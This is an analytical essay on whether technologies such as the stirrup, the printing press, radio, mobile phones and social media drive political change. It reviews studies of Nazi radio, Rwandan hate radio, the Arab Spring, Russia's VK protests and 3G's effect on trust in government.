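The best-known failure of determinist history is the claim that the stirrup produced feudalism, the system in which lords granted land to warriors in return for military service. The historian Lynn White made this claim in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). As Jessica Hemming summarizes his argument in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, stirrups braced a rider so that he could strike with a lance at full force. Charles Martel, the ruler of the Franks, supposedly saw this potential in the 730s and switched from infantry to cavalry. Warhorses were expensive, so he gave his warriors land to support them.

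Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton published a scathing review the next year. In a passage that Encyclopedia.pub quotes, they wrote that technical determinism appeals to people who like "to have complex developments explained by simple causes." Sawyer, who dealt with the stirrup, objected that it could make a new way of fighting possible but could not explain why anyone adopted it. The most damaging evidence came later, beginning in 1970, when Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach used sources from the period to rebut White's case. Pictures suggest that Western riders did not use stirrups until at least a century after Charles Martel. In the 1980s and 1990s, Peter Connolly reconstructed a four-horned Roman saddle and Ann Hyland tested one on her own horse, showing that a rider could use a heavy lance without stirrups.

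Comparisons with other societies also weaken White's argument. John Sloan (1994), in *The Stirrup Controversy*, points out that armored cavalry fought effectively without stirrups long before 700, and that armies elsewhere later had stirrups without feudalism. He also suggests that causation may have run the other way, since a society already dominated by a few strong men with armed followers would naturally choose the weapons that suited them.

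The case for print is stronger than White's, because presses certainly came before Luther and multiplied his writings, whereas White's dates and mechanism both failed. But comparisons weaken the argument about print too, since China and Venice had printing without a Reformation.

White was less of a determinist than his critics made him sound. He wrote in the same book that a new device opens a door but does not force anyone through it. In a 1973 address, published as *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian* (White, 1974), he gave an example of an effect hidden by other events. Someone in Italy in the 1280s could have predicted that eyeglasses would keep older men in their jobs and hold back the careers of the young. Glasses probably had that effect, but so many people died in the following century, especially in the Black Death, that young men were promoted faster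 than before. A historian who looked only at careers would conclude that glasses had no effect, or even the opposite one.

### Does competition force societies to adapt?

"Determinist" was becoming an insult by the time of the stirrup controversy, and it largely remains one in academic writing. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) notes that specialists now prefer to say that society shapes technology, while nearly every influential American who talks about AI describes it as an outside force acting on society.

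The political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a moderate determinism in 2015. He complained that scholars mostly use the word "determinism" to dismiss claims instead of testing them. He also argued that determinists and their opponents, the constructivists, can both be right under different conditions, and that the most important condition is scale. A historian who studies one workshop over ten years will find choices and accidents everywhere. Over several centuries and many countries, much of this variety may cancel out and leave a common direction.

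Dafoe attributes the common direction to military and economic competition. People can use a technology in many ways, or refuse it. But a state whose choice weakens it risks defeat unless it copies its rivals, and a firm in the same position risks bankruptcy. People can therefore choose freely in the short run, but competition narrows the range of choices that survive. Japan shows how this might work. Its rulers greatly reduced the role of firearms during two centuries of peace and near-isolation, but rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

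Competition put much less pressure on states to print. Ottoman armies besieged Vienna in 1529 and 1683, when almost nothing was being printed in Turkish at home. The state took up publishing in earnest only in the 1830s, when it was rebuilding its army and administration after a series of defeats. This fits Dafoe's theory, but the change came nearly four centuries after Gutenberg's invention. A theory that allows for such long delays is hard to refute and not much help in forecasting.

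White's address contains another awkward case, the adoption of cannon. When cannon appeared in Florence in 1326, they were expensive, slow and inaccurate, and the trebuchet (a large stone-thrower with a counterweight) remained the better weapon for at least a hundred years. Yet Europeans had almost abandoned trebuchets by 1400, probably because cannon were loud, impressive and a mark of status. If White is right, rulers at war with one another chose the worse weapon out of vanity, and the choice looked wise only after decades of further work on cannon.

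Even when competition forces a state to adopt a technology, the regime can survive. In the eighteenth century, Britain had a powerful Parliament and no prepublication censorship, while France had an absolute monarchy and a censored press. Both were great powers that printed a great deal. Competition would have hurt a state that gave up printing altogether, but both constitutions survived it for most of the century. Dafoe's mechanism is thus better at explaining why states eventually adopt a technology than why their institutions collapse.

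### Effects that vary can still be large

Johns, Scribner and the critics of White give good reasons to reject any claim that a technology has inevitable effects or the same effects everywhere. Palmer claims the same effect everywhere when she writes that democratizing expression "always aids the democratization of power." Chinese emperors' use of printed classics to train loyal officials is a counterexample.

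But an effect that depends on circumstances can still be large on average. Suppose that printing adds 40 percentage points to the chance of a religious revolt where rival rulers can shelter printers. Suppose it adds nothing where one ruler controls the presses, and subtracts 10 points where the state uses them to strengthen its own authority. The average effect then depends on how common each situation is:

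| Share of societies with rival rulers | Share with one ruler in control | Share where print strengthens the state | Average effect of printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | +17.5 points |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | −0.5 points |

In both rows the constructivists are right that institutions determine what print does. In the top row a determinist would also be right that printing makes revolt much more likely overall. Finding out which row is closer to the truth requires comparing many places, so a detailed account of how one printer won his readers' trust can't settle it. The estimates for German-speaking cities come almost entirely from places with rival rulers, so even if they are accurate, they can't be applied to a society where printers had nowhere else to go.

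## Radio in Weimar Germany and Rwanda

Printers chose where to set up shop for reasons that could also affect a town's religion or politics, whereas radio reception depends largely on physical factors, such as the distance to a transmitter and the hills in between. Economists have used differences in reception to measure the political effects of broadcasts, including those in Germany as the Nazis came to power and in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide.

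### How terrain creates a natural experiment

The strength of a radio signal depends on the transmitter's power and height, the distance to the receiver, and what lies between them. In open space, a receiver twice as far away gets a quarter of the signal. Hills weaken FM signals further, so a ridge can cut off one of two otherwise similar villages. The economist Benjamin Olken introduced a way to compare such villages in a 2009 study of Indonesia.

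Researchers can rarely find two villages that are alike except for their radio reception. They therefore enter the transmitters' positions and power into software that broadcasting engineers use, and calculate the signal at each point on a map. They then adjust for each village's distance from the transmitters, because stations put transmitters where they want an audience, and for its altitude, because high villages get better reception but may differ from low ones in other ways. The remaining variation in signal comes mostly from the hills between the transmitters and the villages, whose locations nobody chose.

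This reasoning can fail if the hills that block a signal also block roads, and so keep out soldiers or party organizers. Villages that receive one station well may also receive another, so a researcher could credit the wrong station. In flat country with powerful transmitters, almost everyone has reception, which leaves few people without it for comparison. People in villages without reception can still carry a radio up a hill or hear the news from a neighbor who did. If a broadcast changes what a general or minister decides, it affects every village at once, so comparing villages cannot detect the effect.

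### Germany before and after January 1933

The Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the First World War and Hitler, controlled the country's radio until its last weeks. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with better and worse access to radio. They measured access mainly by predicted signal strength, and used local subscription rates to check how strong a signal had to be before more people listened.

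When the Weimar government introduced political news that favored it, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. The broadcasts helped the republic, but not nearly enough to stop the Nazis, whose share of the national vote rose from 2.6 percent in May 1928 to 18.3 percent in September 1930 and 37.3 percent in July 1932, before slipping to 33.1 percent that November.

On 30 January 1933 President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, which let the Nazis use the same transmitters. Five weeks later they won 43.9 percent of the vote in the last election that other parties could contest. Adena and colleagues find that pro-Nazi broadcasts during this campaign reversed radio's earlier effect.

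The reversal makes the study more convincing than a single comparison would be. Places with good reception might have been richer or more urban, which could explain why they resisted the Nazis in 1930. But those differences would still have existed in March 1933, so they can't easily explain why the effect of radio changed direction. A confounder could explain the reversal only if its own influence changed at about the same time. That is possible, since the Nazis also used the police and their storm troopers against opponents during the 1933 campaign, and this violence may have been worse in some areas than others.

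It is harder to tell how much of the reversal came from Nazi propaganda and how much from the end of pro-republican news. If government broadcasts had been holding the Nazi vote down, it might have recovered once they stopped, even if nobody found Hitler's speeches persuasive. Control of the transmitters was important under either explanation.

The vote was also only part of how the republic ended. Hindenburg appointed Hitler just after the Nazis had lost votes, when radio had on balance been working against them. Even in the March election they fell short of a majority and relied on nationalist allies. Parliament then gave Hitler the power to make laws without it, while the Communist deputies were in prison, in hiding or abroad. The Nazis gained control of radio by taking over the government, and their broadcasts then helped them consolidate power in a republic that had already begun to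 break down. Adena and colleagues find that propaganda helped the party recruit members during this period.

Once the dictatorship was secure, radio also encouraged ordinary Germans to denounce Jews to the authorities and commit other anti-Semitic acts, but its effect depended on what listeners already believed. Access to radio made people more likely to denounce Jews or write anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* where anti-Semitism had historically been strong, and less likely to do so where it had been weak. Because these effects partly cancel out, a national average would understate the propaganda's effect in the places most receptive to it.

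### Hate radio in Rwanda

In Rwanda, researchers have studied radio's effect on mass killing rather than on votes. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) began broadcasting in July 1993. Its founders belonged to Hutu Power, a coalition of extremists from the Hutu majority, and President Juvénal Habyarimana was one of the station's strongest backers. After Habyarimana's plane was shot down on 6 April 1994, extremists seized the government within days, and RTLM became their mouthpiece. Over about the next hundred days, soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority and many moderate Hutus. RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to exterminate them, and made it clear that the government would not punish the killers.

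In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how much of the violence these broadcasts caused. RTLM had a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the northwest, and a 100-watt one in Kigali, the capital. He calculated the signal for every 90-meter square of land to find what share of each village had reception. Because RTLM's founders probably chose Mount Muhe partly for its location in Hutu Power's political base, he compared villages only with others in the same commune (a local district), after adjusting for distance, altitude and ruggedness.

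There is no record of how many people took part in the killing in each village, so he used prosecutions in the local courts that Rwanda later set up to try suspects. Those courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organized violence, mostly by militias, and about 433,000 for violence as individuals. Among the 1,065 villages he could match with other data, full radio coverage raised the number of people prosecuted by 62 to 69 percent compared with no coverage. But few villages had close to full coverage. A more typical difference in coverage, one standard deviation, raised the number by 12 or 13 percent.

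He also looked for spillovers. Militia violence was higher in villages whose neighbors within 10 kilometers could hear RTLM, whatever their own reception. He found no such effect beyond 10 kilometers and none for individual violence. From these results he calculated how many fewer people would have taken part without the station:

| | Prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Of these, through neighboring villages |
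|---|---|---|---|
| Militia violence | 77,000 | 22,000 (29%) | 16,000 |
| Individual violence | 433,000 | 28,000 (6.5%) | None found |
| Total | 510,000 | 51,000 (9.9%) | 16,000 |

(Because of rounding, the figures do not add up exactly.)

The last row is an estimate of an aggregate effect, which the research on German cities and printing presses could not provide. Yanagizawa-Drott could make one because, among the villages without reception, many were near villages that had it and many were not. But the only spillovers his estimate includes are local. If RTLM helped the extremists in Kigali coordinate, it affected the whole country, and the true total is higher. He also assumes that nothing would have replaced the station. The total would be lower if, without RTLM, the new government had broadcast the same messages on Radio Rwanda, the state station.

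The spillovers are the least precise part of the estimate. In the version he used for the national total, a typical increase in neighbors' coverage raised militia violence by about 44 percent, but his reported margin of error implies a 95 percent range from roughly 10 to 90 percent. That margin accounts for similarities between villages up to 50 kilometers apart. Rubin's estimates for the printing press probably look too precise because they don't account for this kind of similarity.

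Yanagizawa-Drott found that reception of Radio Rwanda, which was less extreme than RTLM, had no detectable effect on violence. This suggests that the content of the broadcasts mattered, not radio reception as such. He also worried that the courts might have prosecuted more thoroughly in some villages than others, so he checked his results against a separate survey of about 2,400 households. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children, mainly sons, which fits what historians know about whom the killers targeted.

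The first check, which found no effect from Radio Rwanda, is hard to interpret because that station may have incited people too. *Studying "Radio Machete"* (Richards, Baele and Coan, 2019) argues that scholars have concentrated on RTLM and neglected Radio Rwanda's part in spreading hateful rhetoric. If Radio Rwanda did incite people, we need to explain why RTLM's incitement worked and Radio Rwanda's did not. One plausible explanation is that Rwandans trusted RTLM more.

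As in Germany, the effect of radio depended on the audience. RTLM's effect was about half as large in communes where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was 6 percentage points higher. This may be because literate people could read newspapers that opposed the extremists. RTLM also had less effect on individual violence where Tutsis made up more of the population, perhaps because attacking them seemed more dangerous.

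### What the killers said

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus doubts that radio drove the genocide. In 2002 he surveyed 210 convicts, chosen at random in 15 prisons, who had confessed to taking part. About 85 percent of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to join the attacks, and nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said someone had recruited them in person, usually a local official or a group of violent men who went from house to house.

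The timing also seemed to him not to fit the idea that radio drove the genocide. Most of the killing happened in April, but the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from the middle of May onward. In some clear cases, RTLM named a person or place and an attack followed, but the judgment of the international court that tried the station's founders lists only about ten, nearly all around Kigali. Even if the real number were twenty times higher, these attacks would be a tiny part of the genocide.

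Straus had transcripts of 34 broadcasts. Only four definitely come from the weeks when most of the killing took place, which is too few to establish that RTLM was relatively mild in April, and eleven have no date. Richards and colleagues criticize the sample as small, dependent on translations and poorly justified, but they do not claim that a better one would change the conclusion.

Straus also argued that RTLM did not reach much of the country. He relied partly on a technician's testimony that the Mount Muhe transmitter was weaker than the 100-watt one in Kigali. The Rwandan broadcasting agency told Yanagizawa-Drott that the Mount Muhe transmitter was ten times stronger than Kigali's. In his data, coverage was better in the north, which Straus had thought was largely out of range. But Straus was right that most villages had poor reception. In the median village, only a tenth of the land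 had a usable signal.

The survey is much stronger evidence, though killers may misremember or lie about their motives. But it conflicts less with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate than it appears to. If RTLM persuaded a militia leader, who then recruited a farmer from the next village, the farmer could truthfully deny being persuaded by radio. Yanagizawa-Drott cites Straus's own interviews to support this explanation. Straus also found that the minority who said radio had incited them were more likely to be leaders and committed more violence. He cautions, however, that radio may have appealed to people who were already the most extreme.

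Straus's main claim is that radio mattered only within a wider context of civil war, an extremist government and local officials able to mobilize their neighbors. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* pointed out in January 2011, when Yanagizawa-Drott's study was still a working paper, that an estimate of radio's effect in that context cannot disprove Straus's claim. In 2019, five years after the study appeared in a journal, Straus published a revised version of his own work, *What Is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?*, and still called the effects "marginal and conditional." Both men's findings imply that most of the killing would have happened without RTLM. They differ mainly over whether to call the share attributable to RTLM small. A share of about a tenth would include some 51,000 participants.

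### Did reception mean listening?

*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Gordon Danning, 2018) challenges the measurement behind the 10 percent figure. Yanagizawa-Drott knew where people could have heard RTLM at home, but not who listened. Danning cites research in Zambia and Kenya, where men carried radios to the fields and listened in groups, and evidence that Rwandans did much the same. Most Rwandan farmland is on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told a crowd what he had heard.

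This concern is reasonable, but it doesn't necessarily mean the estimate is too high. Random errors in measuring who listened would usually make RTLM's effect look smaller than it was. But if people in all villages listened about equally, RTLM could not explain why some villages were more violent than others, and the cause would have to be something else that varies with the terrain. Danning suggests that the local slopes the software takes into account may also have influenced whether families settled on hillsides or in valley bottoms, though he does not show that this produced the pattern.

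He argues that more people may have listened to RTLM than its coverage figures imply, because 34 percent of households owned a radio in 1991 while RTLM reached only about 20 percent of the population. This argument is weak because RTLM did not exist in 1991. People owned radios to hear other stations, so ownership is poor evidence of how many could hear RTLM.

Danning also tested whether knowing a village's reception helps predict its violence. He repeatedly fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages and used it to rank the rest. Given two villages, the model correctly picked the one with more participants 64.4 percent of the time with the radio data and 64.5 percent without it. Danning concludes that reception is probably a flawed measure of listening.

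The result should lower confidence in the estimate somewhat, but a real cause can be almost useless for prediction if it is one of many. Suppose that the number of participants in a village typically differs from the average by a factor of two, for all reasons combined. A cause that typically changes that number by 12 percent would then account for only about 3 percent of the variation (measured in logarithms), and leaving it out would rarely change which of two villages ranked higher. Danning himself says that the finding does not prove RTLM had no effect, in a summary published by FIRE, the American free-speech organization where he worked.

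Hollie Nyseth Brehm compared whole communes and, as Danning reports, found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the amount of killing. A simple comparison of communes could hide a real effect, because the founders' choice of transmitter sites gave better coverage to the north, where fewer Tutsis lived and the rebels arrived sooner. But if violence spread between neighboring villages as much as Yanagizawa-Drott estimates, some of the effect should still appear at the commune level. In earlier work, Nyseth Brehm found that killing began sooner where coverage was better.

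Yanagizawa-Drott had addressed a related problem, errors in the predicted radio coverage, in the original article. Engineers have compared the software's predictions with real signals, and their results suggest that about 80 percent of the variation in predicted coverage is genuine. He calculated that even if the figure were only 40 percent, the errors would not produce spillovers as large as those he found. This answers doubts about where the signal reached, but not Danning's doubts about where people listened.

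RTLM probably increased participation in the genocide, and 10 percent is a reasonable central estimate of the effect. But that estimate comes from one study with an imperfect measure of listening, so the true figure could be considerably lower or higher.

### Who held the transmitter

In Germany, the same transmitters slowed the Nazis' growth and then helped them, because the government that controlled broadcasting had changed. In Rwanda, RTLM was nominally private, but its owners and their allies held power throughout the genocide, and its broadcasts helped them mobilize the population. It did not turn Rwandans against their rulers. The regime fell in July 1994 because a rebel army, the Tutsi-led Rwandan Patriotic Front, defeated it in battle. The rebels had their own radio station, but RTLM was the most popular in the country. Controlling it did not save the government, just as pro-government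 news had not saved the Weimar Republic.

A government can often control radio by occupying a few buildings and hilltops. Pamphlets are harder to control because a pamphleteer needs only a small press and somewhere to hide it. Radio therefore tends to serve whoever already holds power, unless people can hear a station from abroad.

Foreign stations have had mixed effects, according to the studies Danning reviews. In Italy late in the Second World War, sunspots disturbed BBC reception, and researchers found that resistance activity varied with signal quality. Croatian villages that could hear Serbian radio voted more for extreme Croatian nationalists. In East Germany, the communist government could not control what West German television showed, but researchers found no link between access to those programs and the protests that helped bring the government down.

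## Mobile internet, social media and protest

Mobile phones and social media let people talk to each other, while radio listeners hear only what whoever controls the transmitter chooses to broadcast. Many observers therefore expected the newer technologies to help protesters more than governments. The Arab Spring, a wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010, seemed to confirm this. Tunisia's president fled on 14 January 2011. Protests began in Egypt on 25 January, and Hosni Mubarak resigned as president on 11 February after nearly 30 years in power.

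### Who used Facebook in the Arab Spring

Commentators quickly called these uprisings Facebook or Twitter revolutions. Wael Ghonim, a Google executive, ran a Facebook page that promoted the first Egyptian protest. Two days before Mubarak fell, Ghonim told CNN, "If you want to free a society, just give them Internet access." *Cyberactivism in the Egyptian Revolution* (Khamis and Vaughn, 2011) quotes the remark and credits social media with helping to bring about political change.

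Only about 5 percent of Egyptians had a Facebook account at the start of 2011, and far fewer used Twitter. Zeynep Tufekci and Christopher Wilson surveyed about 1,000 people who had joined the demonstrations in Cairo's Tahrir Square and found that about half used Facebook. About 28 percent had first heard of the protests on Facebook, while nearly half had heard from someone face to face. Social media users were more likely to have come on the first day, when nobody knew how many others would turn up, so Facebook may have mattered most in assembling the first crowd. But Mubarak's most committed opponents may also have been the most likely to follow political pages, and they might have come anyway.

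Foreigners may have overestimated Twitter's role in the uprisings because they were the main audience for tweets about the events. Sean Aday and colleagues tracked clicks on links in these tweets and found that most came from outside the region.

Regimes also did not fall where the internet was most widespread. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that more than half of Bahrainis used the internet in 2010, compared with about one in eight Yemenis. Bahrain's monarchy crushed protests with the help of Saudi troops, while Yemen's president had to give up power. Two countries are a small sample, but the contrast makes it hard to argue that widespread internet access was either sufficient or necessary for a regime to fall.

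### When Egypt cut the internet

In the early hours of 28 January, Mubarak's government shut down almost all internet service and the mobile networks, but the protests kept growing. Gerbaudo (2013), in *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'*, cites estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 people in Tahrir Square on 25 January and more than 200,000 in central Cairo on 28 January. This growth suggests that the protests did not depend on constant online communication.

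The political scientist Navid Hassanpour (2012) argued in *Le Monde diplomatique* that the blackout itself helped the protests grow, for three reasons. It drew in people who had taken no interest in politics, forced them to go out and talk face to face, and scattered the protests. Police who had been able to contain one gathering in Tahrir now faced crowds all over the city. Hassanpour's original paper counted eight separate protests in Cairo that day, according to a critical commentary by Slee (2011).

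In Hassanpour's model, fewer connections could lead to more protest because each person joins once a large enough share of their contacts has joined. Someone with two friends who are protesting and eighteen who are not stays at home, because only 10 percent of their contacts are protesting. If a blackout cuts off fifteen of the eighteen, the two protesters make up 40 percent of the remaining contacts, which may be enough. The result depends on which links disappear, since a blackout that cut off the two protesters would have the opposite effect.

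However, 28 January was a Friday. Activists had already called for a "Friday of Anger", midday prayers brought people together at mosques across the city, and the Muslim Brotherhood, Egypt's largest opposition movement, had decided to take part. The protests would probably have grown and spread even without the blackout. Hassanpour also notes that protests in Syria grew when its government shut down the internet on 3 June 2011, but that day was a Friday too.

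Some of the 15 middle-class activists Gerbaudo interviewed had also prepared for a shutdown by posting meeting points on Facebook well in advance, so the site had already helped them organize before the government blocked it. His interviewees thought the blackout angered young people who had been indifferent to politics and sent others into the streets because they could no longer follow events from home. This is plausible, but people who had already joined a successful revolt are not the best source on why others joined.

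There is better evidence that the blackout changed where people protested than that it made the protests larger. As Hassanpour notes, people converged on Tahrir again once the networks came back, although the regime was much weaker by then. Slee likewise thinks the paper's main point is that media reshape protest.

The crowds overwhelmed the police, but they did not remove Mubarak on their own. Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, writes that the army stayed practically neutral and then played a major part in his fall. A council of generals took over and suspended the constitution, which makes this a regime breakdown. Egyptians elected a president in 2012, and the army removed him a year later.

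### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

Russia offers a better comparison than Egypt because people in some Russian cities used social media far more than people in others, whereas in Egypt one event affected the whole country at once. On 4 December 2011 the ruling party, United Russia, won a parliamentary election that many Russians thought it had rigged, and protests broke out across the country the following weekend. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) estimates how much VK, Russia's most popular social network, contributed to protests in 625 cities outside Moscow and Saint Petersburg.

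Simply comparing cities would be misleading, because young, educated cities might have both more VK users and more protesters. The economists therefore used an accident of VK's history as an instrument. Pavel Durov launched the network in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and approved the first accounts himself. His fellow students joined early, followed by their friends and relatives back home. Cities that happened to have sent more students from Durov's five-year age group to the university therefore had more VK users in 2011. The economists controlled for how many students each city had sent several years earlier and later, to account for its general ties to Saint Petersburg.

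"Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence From Russia" estimated that 10 percent more VK users in a city raised its chance of having a protest by 4.5 to 4.8 percentage points and the number of protesters by about 19 percent. People protested in about 13 percent of the cities in the analysis, so the effect on the chance of a protest is large.

But VK also seemed to increase support for the government. By the original estimates, a 10 percent increase in VK users raised United Russia's share of the 2011 vote by 2 to 2.6 points, and pro-government candidates also did better in the presidential elections of 2008 and 2012. In a survey a few weeks before the protests, people in cities with more VK users were less likely to say they were ready to protest. Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK helped existing opponents of the government organize but did not create more opponents. Consistent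 with this explanation, VK's effect on protest was larger in bigger cities, where coordination is harder, and there were fewer protests where users were split between VK and Facebook, even though people discussed the alleged fraud on both.

### An error in the VK study

While reusing their data for another project, the economists discovered that they had the wrong coordinates for 58 of the 625 cities. They report the consequences in *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* (2023). Two of their control variables were a city's distances from Moscow and Saint Petersburg. When they corrected these distances, the number of students from Durov's cohort no longer predicted VK use. Their preferred solution is to use driving distances instead of straight lines:

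| | Original | Corrected straight lines | Driving distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra VK users where Durov's cohort was 10% larger | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Strength of the instrument (*F* statistic; about 10 or more is usually adequate) | 11.0 | 0.7 | 14.4 |
| Effect of 10% more VK users on the chance of a protest | 4.7 points | 20.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 95% range | 2 to 18 | No usable limits | 2 to 12 |

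The instrument failed in the middle column. The estimate there is huge and meaningless because calculating it means dividing by a number close to zero.

Enikolopov and colleagues call this a technical problem. The corrected distances to the two cities are almost perfectly correlated, and controlling for two nearly identical variables can make a regression unreliable. They show that the original result returns if they control for only one distance or add random noise to one. They also argue that driving distance is a better measure because students traveled by road.

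Their own figures cast doubt on this explanation. Near-duplicate controls normally make estimates less precise. Here, the estimated link between Durov's cohort and VK use shrank by almost four fifths, but its margin of error also became somewhat smaller, and the regression predicted VK use better. This suggests that being closer to Saint Petersburg than to Moscow was a good predictor of VK use, and that the student numbers had partly been a proxy for it. Adding noise, or dropping one of the distances, would hide that.

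With any of these distances, cities that had sent more students in Durov's cohort were more likely to have protests, but it is less certain that VK was the reason. The evidence that VK helped the government is weaker after the correction. For the 2011 election, the government's estimated gain from 10 percent more users falls to between 1.5 and 1.9 points, and in two of the four versions the 95 percent range includes zero.

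The protests did not threaten the regime for long. In May 2012 a Moscow rally ended in clashes with the police, and the government prosecuted more than 30 activists. Enikolopov and colleagues link the movement's decline to these prosecutions and to its lack of tangible achievements.

### Mobile phones and African downturns

Even basic mobile phones can help people organize when they have something to protest about. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) combined maps of mobile coverage across Africa from 1998 to 2012 with records of protests and surveys of who took part. They found that phones helped mass mobilization only during economic downturns, when people have more grievances and give up less by protesting because work is scarce. The surveys suggest that phones made people respond more strongly to the state of the economy and to whether their neighbors were protesting.

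A downturn therefore changes how much phones increase protest, so researchers cannot treat it only as a separate cause to subtract. Suppose an area has 10 protests in an ordinary year, with or without phones. In a slump it has 12 without phones and 15 with them. The three extra protests would not have happened without phones, but they would not have happened without the slump either. A forecast based on phones alone would wrongly predict extra protests in good years.

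Phone companies could have put masts in places where unrest was already growing, so *Liberation Technology* also uses lightning frequency as an instrument for mobile coverage. Lightning damages equipment and makes coverage more expensive, so networks spread more slowly where it is common. In the working-paper version, this method gave estimates that were, if anything, larger. But lightning could also slow the spread of electricity and computers, which might affect politics in other ways.

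Manacorda and Tesei say in a summary of their findings that digital technology could promote democratic progress if people use it appropriately. Their data are about protests, however, and many African rulers survived large protests during the years the data cover.

### 3G and trust in government

Third-generation (3G) networks let people browse the web and watch videos on their phones. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) uses surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 to measure how 3G affected public opinion, comparing regions of the same country that got it at different times. In the average region, 3G reached another 39 percent of the population over the decade. This lowered confidence in the national government by about 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent, and raised the share of people who thought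 the government corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77 percent.

The drop in confidence occurred only in countries that did not censor the internet. 3G also increased internet use in countries with censorship, so this finding helps rule out the idea that smartphones make people distrustful whatever they read on them. Among countries with a free internet, the drop was larger where the government controlled newspapers and television, presumably because people there had more to learn online.

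The effect of 3G on confidence in government also depended on how corrupt the government was. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, confidence rose with 3G. Elsewhere, real corruption scandals, including revelations from the Panama Papers (leaked records of offshore companies), changed opinion more in regions with 3G than in those without it. So some of the distrust that seems to come from the technology comes from people finding out the truth. Guriev and colleagues could not test how much false stories contributed, although they describe the use of such stories in Brazil's 2018 election.

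Several checks make the result fairly convincing. Confidence did not start to fall before 3G arrived. 3G had no effect on confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet. Older phone networks, which carried little besides calls and texts, did not reduce approval of the government. The economists got similar results with the lightning instrument, but Manacorda and Tesei used the same instrument, so any flaw in it would affect both studies.

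In Europe, the loss of confidence affected elections. Across 102 parliamentary elections in 33 countries, the typical expansion of 3G reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Such results can change who governs without a regime breakdown, and even a historic loss may leave a ruling party in office. Guriev and colleagues cite researchers who credit the internet with helping to end the Malaysian ruling coalition's 40-year monopoly on power. The coalition lost its two-thirds majority in 2008 but governed for another ten years.

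### Paying people to leave Facebook

Experiments on individuals have found much smaller effects. In a study published in 2024, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They paid a randomly chosen group to stay off the platform for six weeks, while the rest stayed off for one. Staying off either platform longer reduced political participation, mainly online activities such as posting about politics. It had almost no effect on turnout, polarization or belief that the election was legitimate, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects. Staying off Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Donald Trump, but that result did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

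An experiment in Brazil had a similar result. Tiago Ventura and colleagues (2025) paid people to stop receiving photos and videos on WhatsApp before the 2022 election. The participants saw much less misinformation, but their beliefs and polarization hardly changed.

Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues published a systematic review of the wider literature in 2023, covering 496 articles. Studies often linked digital media to more political participation and better access to information, especially in autocracies and new democracies. In established democracies, they more often found links to distrust, populism and polarization. Most of the studies were correlational, so even when many agree, a shared confounder could explain their results. Still, the differences between political systems suggest that an experiment on Americans is a poor guide to digital media's effects in Egypt or Russia.

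### How small effects on people can produce large protests

A protest needs only a small share of a city's residents. In the Russian cities that had protests, only about 0.4 percent of residents took part, or about 470 people in a city of average size. If 10 percent more VK users increased that number by 19 percent, about 90 more people would have come, fewer than one resident in a thousand. An opinion survey would miss a change that small, but the crowd would be noticeably bigger. The small share of protesters also explains how VK could have increased both protest and support for the government, since the two increases came from different people.

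The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a tiny change can also decide whether a crowd forms. In his example, 100 people are in a square. One will riot alone, the second will join if one person is rioting, the third if two are, and so on, until all 100 are rioting. If the second person instead waits for two rioters, only the first person riots, even though the average willingness to riot is almost the same in both crowds. In Russian cities, VK use had no visible relationship with protest until about a quarter of the population used it, which fits a threshold of this kind.

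Paying scattered individuals to log off Facebook also leaves the network in place, so they can still hear about a protest from friends who read about it there. The experiment therefore measures a relative effect, like a comparison between German cities with and without a printing press, and could miss most of the aggregate effect. Removing Facebook from a whole country might change much more, or people might move to another platform.

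Finding small effects on individuals doesn't rule out large effects, but this reasoning isn't evidence that large effects exist. Small effects on individuals may also have no larger consequence, because most crowds never reach the point where one more person matters.

### Nepal, September 2025

On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government ordered internet companies to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube, because the platforms had not registered with the authorities. Four days later, young people marched in Kathmandu, the capital, and police shot into the crowds. At least 19 people died that day. The government lifted the ban that night, but on 9 September crowds burned the parliament building, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in all.

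The ban angered people, but they had many other reasons to protest. About a fifth of young Nepalis were unemployed, and millions of families depended on relatives working abroad. The same few party leaders had been taking turns in office for years. In the weeks before the ban, videos contrasting the luxurious lives of politicians' children with the poverty of ordinary people had spread on TikTok. TikTok had registered, so it stayed available during the ban.

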